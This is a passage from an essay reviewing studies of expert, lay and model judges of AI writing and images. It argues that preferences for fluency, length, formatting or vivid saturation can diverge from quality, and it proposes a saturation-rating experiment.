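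*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which has a very similar design and may share some of the same readers, also reports the reasons judges gave for their choices. Experts chose human writing over prompted AI writing 82.7% of the time, and lay judges did so 44% of the time. Lay judges often said they chose a passage because it "flows well" or was easier to follow. These are real virtues, but a model's text can have them while conveying little.

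Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno found a similar division in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which pools 1,471 stories and 101 readers from five earlier studies and works out which of 17 story features best predict each reader's choices. One group, mostly lay readers, gave weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave weight to the development of themes, variety of expression and how emotion changes through a story. But the lay readers and the experts had judged different collections, with business students rating film synopses and critics rating stories from *The New Yorker*, so some of the division may come from the texts. Chakrabarty's experiment is stronger on this point because both groups judged the same kind of excerpt.

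Model judges agree more with ordinary readers than with experts, and may differ from experts even more than those readers do. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model judge's scores differed from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity it rated, and that it systematically favoured stories written by AI. The judge wasn't told who wrote each story, so its preference must come from the prose. *LitBench* (2025) is more encouraging, finding that the best general-purpose models come close to judges specially trained to evaluate creative writing. But it measures quality by readers' upvotes, so a judge could do well on it while missing the same flaws those readers miss.

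### Whether the preferred version is simply better

One could argue that if people prefer a vivid picture or a full, fluent answer, it is better for them, and that calling it a caricature only expresses an expert's taste. This argument has some force for fiction. Someone who wants an absorbing page before bed need not want what a writing teacher wants, and the same story could be a caricature to one reader and an improvement to another. Anyone reporting results on fiction should at least state whose judgment they used.

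The reply doesn't hold for model judges, because satisfying a model's preference for bullet points doesn't in itself benefit anyone. A model's preference matters only as a prediction of what people would choose or what would serve them, and Soumik's formatting pairs show how inaccurate that prediction can be. The reply also fails where an answer can be wrong. A padded medical answer with an invented statistic is no better for a patient who finds it impressive.

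Someone who picks the longer of two answers may still find an answer ten times as long tiresome. Preference can rise with length up to a point and then fall, and a choice between two answers below that point doesn't show where it is. When people went through ten steps of a model's revisions to a document, extra text lowered their ratings even when each addition was correct.

The same reader's first impression and considered judgment could also differ, but there is little evidence on this. The studies of fiction compare different people, and experts differ from general readers in training, taste and familiarity with AI prose as well as in how closely they read. None of these studies seems to have collected judgments from the same readers at a glance and again after rereading. If general readers moved towards the experts' view on a second reading, the reply would be much weaker, but if they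 didn't, the difference would look more like one of taste.

There is less evidence for pictures. The guidance experiments mostly measured saturation alongside automatic metrics rather than people's ratings. The people who judged IQA-Adapter's pictures never saw the over-stylised ones, so their votes don't show when people stop wanting more colour.

Researchers could easily find the saturation people like most by taking one generated picture, changing only its saturation in small steps, and asking some people to rate single versions and others to choose between pairs. In a pair, the more vivid version may win partly because it makes the other look dull. If people who saw one version at a time preferred less saturation than those who compared pairs, then scorers trained on paired comparisons would be learning to reward more saturation than people prefer in a picture seen alone.
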